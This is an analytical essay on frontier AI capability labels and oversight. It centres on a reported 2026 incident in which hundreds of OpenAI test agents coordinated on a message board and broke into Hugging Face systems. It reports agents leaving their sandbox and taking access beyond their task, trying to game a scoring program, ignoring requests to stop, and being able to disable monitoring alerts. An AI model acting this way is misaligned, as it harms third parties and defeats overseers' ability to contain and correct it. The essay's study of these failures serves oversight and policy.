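In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Of the 533 agents already on the board at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, although agents recognised that it was outside their task.

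The agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how this check worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

### Who noticed

Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents were the first to detect the intrusion. They stopped it, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems prompted a wider investigation, and a day later staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were involved.

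OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that they did not need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

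Such behaviour can lead to a corrected label only if someone notices it and tells the people who assign labels. There may be much more of it than the public knows. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

### Separating Sol from the prototype

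OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, rates Sol High in cybersecurity but below Critical. OpenAI ruled out Critical after multi-day campaigns in which Sol searched for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. Sol found promising flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was Sol's judgement about which leads deserved more work.

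Outside testers had reached similar conclusions. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak defences, if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. Irregular said Sol had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but still saw limitations against hardened targets. OpenAI cautioned in its announcement of the model that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used".

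The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence against the finding on Sol than it first appears, because Wijk and colleagues estimate that Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved (about 35 of the 700) and the prototype for about 95%.

The Sol agents also relied heavily on what others had found. One repeated an attack that another agent had already worked out and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but failed to get wider access from there. Others copied small amounts of private data. These actions harmed Hugging Face, but repeating a known attack is a much weaker ability than discovering one. After the incident, OpenAI still described Sol as High on 7 August and gave the same label to the new version it released that month.

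In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the prototype "even more capable" than Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable to Sol in scale but gives it no capability label. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it for research. The Preparedness Framework may not have required a label, because OpenAI never planned to release the prototype and could have argued that its internal use was not significant.

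The incident is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI labelled Sol too low, but much better evidence that a model can do serious damage before its developer has published any label for it.

### Was the prototype Critical?

The table compares OpenAI's two alternative conditions for Critical with what the agents did. Most of the agents ran on the prototype. The first four rows cover the condition about unknown flaws, and the last two cover the condition about carrying out an attack when given only a goal.

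| Part of the definition | What happened in July | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Develops working attacks on unknown flaws | Agents did this in software at both OpenAI and Hugging Face | Close |
| Needs no human intervention | No person directed the attack | Close |
| Covers flaws of every severity | Agents gained very extensive access, but that does not show they could exploit every kind of flaw | Unclear |
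| Succeeds against many hardened critical systems | Agents attacked a connected chain of systems, mainly at two companies | Weak |
| Devises and carries out a new strategy from start to finish | Agents got from an isolated test environment into another company's infrastructure | Fairly close |
| Needs only a high-level goal | Agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves | Close |

The word "many" is the main obstacle to meeting the condition about unknown flaws. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, but these were copies of the same service, so agents could use the same flaws on all of them. If each machine counted separately, almost any successful attack on a large company would be an attack on "many" systems. It is also doubtful that Hugging Face is a critical system in the way a hospital or power grid is, although many AI developers depend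 on it.

The condition about attacking from a bare goal fits better, because it refers to "hardened targets" but doesn't say there must be many. OpenAI's technical report supports this reading by concluding that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The agents had administrator-level or similar access across several groups of servers within 13 hours of first running code on a single Hugging Face worker. A person who gave a model a goal and got this result would probably consider the attack complete.

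Agents had found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, so they did not have to defeat every defence to get started. OpenAI concedes that groups of agents do not fundamentally change how computer intrusion works, so the strategy may have been new mainly in its scale and coordination. The framework does not explain how new a strategy has to be.

Accounts also differ on whether the attack succeeded. OpenAI says the agents completed their objectives. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents never discovered a general way to fool the scoring program, which was the aim of most of their work, and that they turned away from Hugging Face partly because they learned so little there. For a capability label, though, the fact that the agents broke in matters more than how little they found, because someone with a more destructive goal could have used the same access to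 do much more harm.

A precautionary Critical label for the prototype would therefore have been reasonable after the incident, based on its ability to carry out a whole attack. The evidence that it could defeat many different hardened systems is too limited to meet the other condition. The case for Astra is almost the reverse, because OpenAI's published tests provided the strongest evidence on unknown flaws and weaker evidence on whole attacks.

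### One agent or a group

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what "the model" can do, but it was a group of agents that broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work.

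A large group can succeed where almost every member fails. Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding the one flaw that makes an attack possible. If 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

Once one agent shares the discovery, all 700 can use it. A developer that tested the model with ten separate runs would have only about a 5% chance of seeing the discovery, and might reasonably conclude that the model lacked the ability.

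One could object that this makes the label depend on the attacker's budget, since almost any model might look dangerous with enough copies. The agents that drove the incident also used far more computing power for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can normally buy. The group was often inefficient, with agents duplicating each other's work, blocking shared resources and ignoring requests to stop.

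OpenAI says it wants its capability tests to show what a model can do with strong supporting software. If copies of a model can work together effectively, that is part of what the model can do, and a government or criminal group could pay for hundreds of copies. A test intended to rule out Critical capability should therefore let many copies share their findings, at least on a scale that a well-funded attacker could afford.

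### Would OpenAI's product safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI believes its product safeguards would have prevented the attack, based on tests it ran afterwards. In preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and supporting software used in its products. OpenAI also ran records of the incident through a second model that reviews risky actions. This model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

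In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its production safeguards "would have detected" the incident as unsafe. By 1 September, it was saying that they would have prevented it. This is a stronger claim, because detecting an attack prevents it only if someone or something then stops the agents in time. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the claim but thought it likely that OpenAI's cyber filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions.

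Even if OpenAI is right, the models could still have been as capable as the incident suggests, because its labels don't take safeguards into account. Suppose safeguards had reduced the number of attacking agents from 700 to seven. Each of the seven would still have the same skills, and one might be enough, because a single agent can make a discovery that hundreds of others then use. OpenAI's claim is relevant to whether it could safely sell Sol, but not to whether Sol or the prototype was High or Critical.

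For the same reason, the model with the highest label may not be the one most likely to misbehave. Astra is more capable than Sol, but in OpenAI's tests inspired by the incident, Sol often tried to attack its surroundings and Astra never did. A label helps people judge how bad an attack could be, but they need other evidence to estimate how likely the model is to start one.

On 19 July, agents running on another internal model from Astra's family regained administrator access to a service inside OpenAI, using material that earlier agents had left behind. This model's later training differed from Astra's, and using such material is easier than breaking in without it. Nineteen days later, OpenAI first warned that Astra might be Critical, but it based that finding on its tests and on expert assessments.

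Like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had incidents in 2026 in which their models caused trouble during tests, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. Comparing any such incident fairly with a label requires knowing which version of the model was running and whether that version had a label. The prototype shows how easily an incident could be blamed on a released model when an unreleased one carried out most of it.

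### An automated intern and a quarter of the work

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had an automated research intern, and Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research work in August. Both companies' safety findings sound much more modest. OpenAI had found in July and again in August that Sol was below High in AI self-improvement. Its short September safety overview for Astra gives the model's Critical label in cybersecurity but does not mention self-improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

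The claims and the findings can all be true because they measure different things.

| Statement | What it is about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | The kind of work a system can do | How much faster the whole company works |
| Sol is below High in AI self-improvement | The model's effect on OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024 | How much of the work the model does |
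| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work | Who or what led the work | Whether the work was finished sooner |
| Anthropic has seen no sustained doubling due to AI | The pace of progress | Whether there has been a smaller speed-up |

An intern is more junior than the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's High threshold and needs more supervision. Suppose an intern does work each week that would take a researcher eight hours, but the researcher spends five hours checking it. The researcher then gets 43 hours' worth of work done in a 40-hour week, an increase of less than 8%. A company could honestly announce that it had such an intern and also report that the intern's effect was far below High.

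OpenAI's test results for Sol were also mixed. One test used 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Sol did meaningfully better than earlier models but solved only some of them. It also performed strongly at making low-level code run faster on OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI had replaced some of its older self-improvement tests because models were close to the maximum score or some problems turned out to be unsolvable. The current tests measure parts of a researcher's job, so OpenAI still has to judge how much Sol's ability to do those parts speeds up research as a whole.

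### Can a quarter of the work double the pace?

Anthropic's figure of 26% sounds as though it should have a large effect on the pace of research. In a simple model, let f be the share of research time that AI takes over completely. If people spend no time at all on that share and everything else takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f)

With f = 0.26, the factor is about 1.35, so Anthropic would have been well short of doubling its pace even if Claude's share of the work had taken people no time. AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace.

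The real effect could be smaller. Researchers often have to wait for experiments to run, and an AI system cannot shorten that wait just by writing code faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 for experiments and 50 for people's work. Removing 26% of people's work leaves 87 days, so the project is only about 1.15 times as fast. Claude may also lead some tasks that nobody would have done otherwise. If a team completes the same 74 tasks as before and Claude adds 26 minor ones, Claude leads 26% of the tasks, but the original 74 are finished no sooner.

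The effect could also be larger, because Claude presumably helps with work that people lead. If it made the other 74% of the work about one and a half times as fast, the total speed-up would be about twofold (1.5 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 2.03). The 26% figure therefore cannot prove that Anthropic's finding is right. The finding depends just as much on how Claude affects the rest of the work and on whether any increase lasts, which is hard to judge from one month's figure.

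Anthropic also has to decide how much of its progress is due to AI. Suppose its research moves 2.4 times as fast as before, partly because the company has more staff and computing power. If those account for a factor of 1.5, AI accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6. If they account for a factor of only 1.2, AI has doubled the pace. Two careful people could disagree from the same research results about whether AI had doubled the pace, because nobody can observe how fast the research would have moved without it.

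### Where the claims and labels conflict

The tension is likely to grow as the intern becomes more reliable, even if it never learns to do more advanced work. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example supervises eight copies. They do 64 hours' worth of work, but checking it takes all 40 hours of the researcher's week. Replacing them with a full-time engineer who needed five hours of supervision would raise the total to 75 hours. But if the copies became reliable enough to need only one hour of checking each, the researcher would have 32 hours left for other work, and the total with the copies would be 96.

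In this example, better reliability alone takes the effect from below that of one engineer to well above it. OpenAI could keep calling the system an intern after its overall effect had reached High, because each copy would still do junior work. The calculation assumes enough junior work for eight copies, which some researchers may not have. But it shows why a developer should reassess the label when it starts using many more copies or checks them less, as well as when it trains a new model.

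The investigation of the break-in accidentally produced the best detailed evidence of how much checking is still needed. Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read, so they used agents running on Sol to analyse them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but they missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would not have made most of these errors.

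They also say that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. Agents wrote nearly all the pages, but people still had to choose the questions, look for mistakes and decide what to believe. The task was to investigate transcripts, not to develop AI, so it cannot show how much faster OpenAI's researchers work with AI. It does fit the pattern in which AI does a large share of the work, but the speed at which people can check that work limits the overall speed-up.

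The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the same weakness on a larger scale. They divided up a difficult research project, built tools for each other and worked for days without human help. A developer looking for signs of automated research would have found plenty, but much of the project rested on the mistaken belief that the scoring program would check the agents' methods. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had a way to produce answers that the program would have accepted.

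## Who outside the company can check or enforce a label?

California can punish a developer that breaks its own safety framework or lies about following it, but it cannot change a model's label. The European Commission can restrict a model whatever its label. Outside researchers can inspect some of the evidence behind a label, usually on terms the developer has agreed to.

### What California can enforce

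California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act requires them to publish and follow a safety framework that covers thresholds, testing and safeguards (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

When the company deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which can appear in a system card. They must include the results and the part that outside evaluators played. For models used internally, the company sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, and the public can't obtain them with a records request. Officials may therefore learn about a model that nobody outside the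 company has used, but only from the company's own account.

The Attorney General enforces the act, according to *SB 53* (2025), a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Suppose a developer finds that Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, is below High in biology, and the Attorney General's experts disagree. If the developer skipped a test that its framework promises, the state could sue over that. If it ran every test but made a questionable judgement, the state would have a much weaker case, because frameworks like OpenAI's leave that judgement to the company.

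The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake about a borderline model would probably not break the law. The act protects employees who report a dishonest finding, which would be a violation.

A company that promises little in its framework has little to comply with. It can also change a threshold, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

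A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the act defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law in August (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

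### Which framework does the law enforce?

OpenAI's High and Critical labels come from its Preparedness Framework, not from the Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote to meet its legal obligations. In the latter, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

In September, The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, accused OpenAI of never assigning the tiers. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra don't mention them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. Each violation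 of the law carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

For cybersecurity and biology, the missing tiers may be mostly a documentation problem, since Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the High and Critical definitions. The complaint is stronger for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no label for it, so a reader can't substitute a High or Critical finding for the missing tier. OpenAI could have avoided this dispute by publishing a short table of tiers with each model.

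### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version largely follows California's law, so developers still write their own thresholds. But under the agreement Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours.

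KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois Senate Bill 315, passed in 2026, as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. An auditor could catch a skipped test or a result that the company left out of its report, but KTVU does not mention a power to replace the company's finding.

California had dropped audits from its own law, Senate Bill 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, expected audits to return under the next governor. But Governor Newsom himself signed two bills in September 2026 that create a state framework for independent AI auditing, according to *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* in AI Central, an opinion newsletter.

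The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, a year after the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, it has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

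The AI Act also has its own label, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this class. The Commission can also put a model there on its own initiative, and it can reject a developer's arguments against that classification. This is the closest an official comes to overruling a label, but it applies only to the Act's own category. The Commission could not change OpenAI's "High" to "Critical". It could conclude that OpenAI had assessed a risk badly and demand stronger safeguards, which would have much the same practical effect.

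### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants he has yet to name. He filed in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance.

California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies.

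A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The complaint alleges that OpenAI protects the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while it trains and experiments with them. Capability tests have to run without refusals, so the state's case is strongest on containment. A court order to keep every product safeguard on during testing would make labels less accurate, but an order requiring secure test environments and monitoring would not.

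The complaint cites more than 80 losses of control, but Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* refers to "at least 80" reported cyber incidents, and Bonta's own statement mentions 80 known ones. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The term "loss of control" could cover both an agent that briefly reached the internet and one that took over a server.

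California alleges that in several of the incidents, agents attacked databases of widely used code and foreign government databases that held health information. The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI reported in early October that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

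Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In a disclosure framework published in September, OpenAI had promised to lean towards transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. If the accusation is true, the company told Bonta less than that promise implied.

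California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would bring $400,000 in penalties, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The court could count many more, for instance one for each misled customer, but the order would probably still matter more to the company than the fines.

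The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not Senate Bill 53. Its introduction accuses OpenAI of ignoring "its own internal policies" without naming the Preparedness Framework. Both documents could still come into the case, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute, and a published framework could serve as evidence of what OpenAI told the public. But neither of the two laws cited requires the state to prove that OpenAI labelled a model incorrectly.

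OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General's Office. Other developers have had similar incidents, so the complaint of unequal treatment has some basis, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI's own statements about its testing were misleading.

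No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no further filing by either side.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

The four outside assessors that OpenAI announced on the day California sued will work inside the company. Earlier work by outsiders was on a smaller scale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. Each developer then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

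In the summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to examine OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI had the right to redact the broad summary released to the public, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

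The November agreements cover different work.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| METR | Harmful or unauthorised behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Checkpoints from that run, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
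| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, approved researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and fix faults | Internal models and systems, with what Goodfire calls "deep access" |

The publication rules also differ. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This is better than the summer arrangement because readers will at least know that something is missing.

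thezvi notes that Transluce can't publicly share results about internal-only models. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an inspector. METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it examines. OpenAI's description of that work, as thezvi quotes it, includes no publication terms. A broader METR study of monitoring still depends on an agreement about its scope.

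### The promise of employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers say the November terms fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

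That last rule could discourage the employees an assessor most needs to hear from, because someone who thinks a manager ignored a bad test result would have to raise it with the company's knowledge. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also criticised the terms. OpenAI had recently fired them, according to thezvi, over the sharing of information in an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that before he left he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already made the promise publicly.

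Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had suggested a higher standard in October, under which assessors would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI's own footnote supports the magazine's criticism. In it, the company acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

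OpenAI responds that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Developers also fear that an assessor could take trade secrets to a rival. These are fair reasons to begin with a limited trial, but they do less to justify having promised more in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that includes independent assessments of safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy the accord but still break Altman's promise.

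For checking labels, an assessment's scope matters even more than the assessor's access. The four assessments concern alignment, monitoring and training, and none is meant to check whether OpenAI put a model on the correct side of a capability threshold. Thezvi also points out that none checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Apollo could have full access to Slack and still have no reason to ask whether Astra should be labeled High in biology.

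In September, before OpenAI made its pledge, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with the access of an employee. In mid-November, NPR still described this as a programme Anthropic had said it would set up, and named no evaluators or terms. Anthropic's existing policy is more limited. It provides for an outside review of a Risk Report when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Until Anthropic publishes terms, it is unclear whether its evaluators will have more freedom than OpenAI's.

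### How to read a label

Readers can check a good deal themselves with the following steps, which work for most system cards. If the developer leaves out an answer, that is a reason for caution.

1. Find the checkpoint that the testers used. If it is the version on sale, the results apply to the product. They may stop applying after an update, or once customers connect the model to better tools.

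2. Find out which safeguards were on. A test with refusals switched off can show what the model is able to do, while a test of the finished product shows only what a customer can get from it.

3. Count the attempts. If a model failed every one of at least 20 independent tries, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a rough upper limit on its success rate, such as 5% after 60 failures. The limit holds only for the set-up tested.

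4. Look up the exact clause and the edition of the framework. This shows whether the developer claims to have established a capability or only says it can't rule one out. It also shows whether the threshold changed shortly before the decision. It can't show whether the threshold is in the right place.

5. Identify the stage. Together with the label, the stage determines which safeguards the developer should already have in place. It doesn't reveal how many copies are running or which systems they can reach.

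6. Ask who else saw the evidence, and what they saw. An outsider who ran separate tests can catch a faulty score, while one who read the company's summary can only check its reasoning. If the developer chose the scope or could remove findings, even a favourable review leaves open whatever lay outside it.
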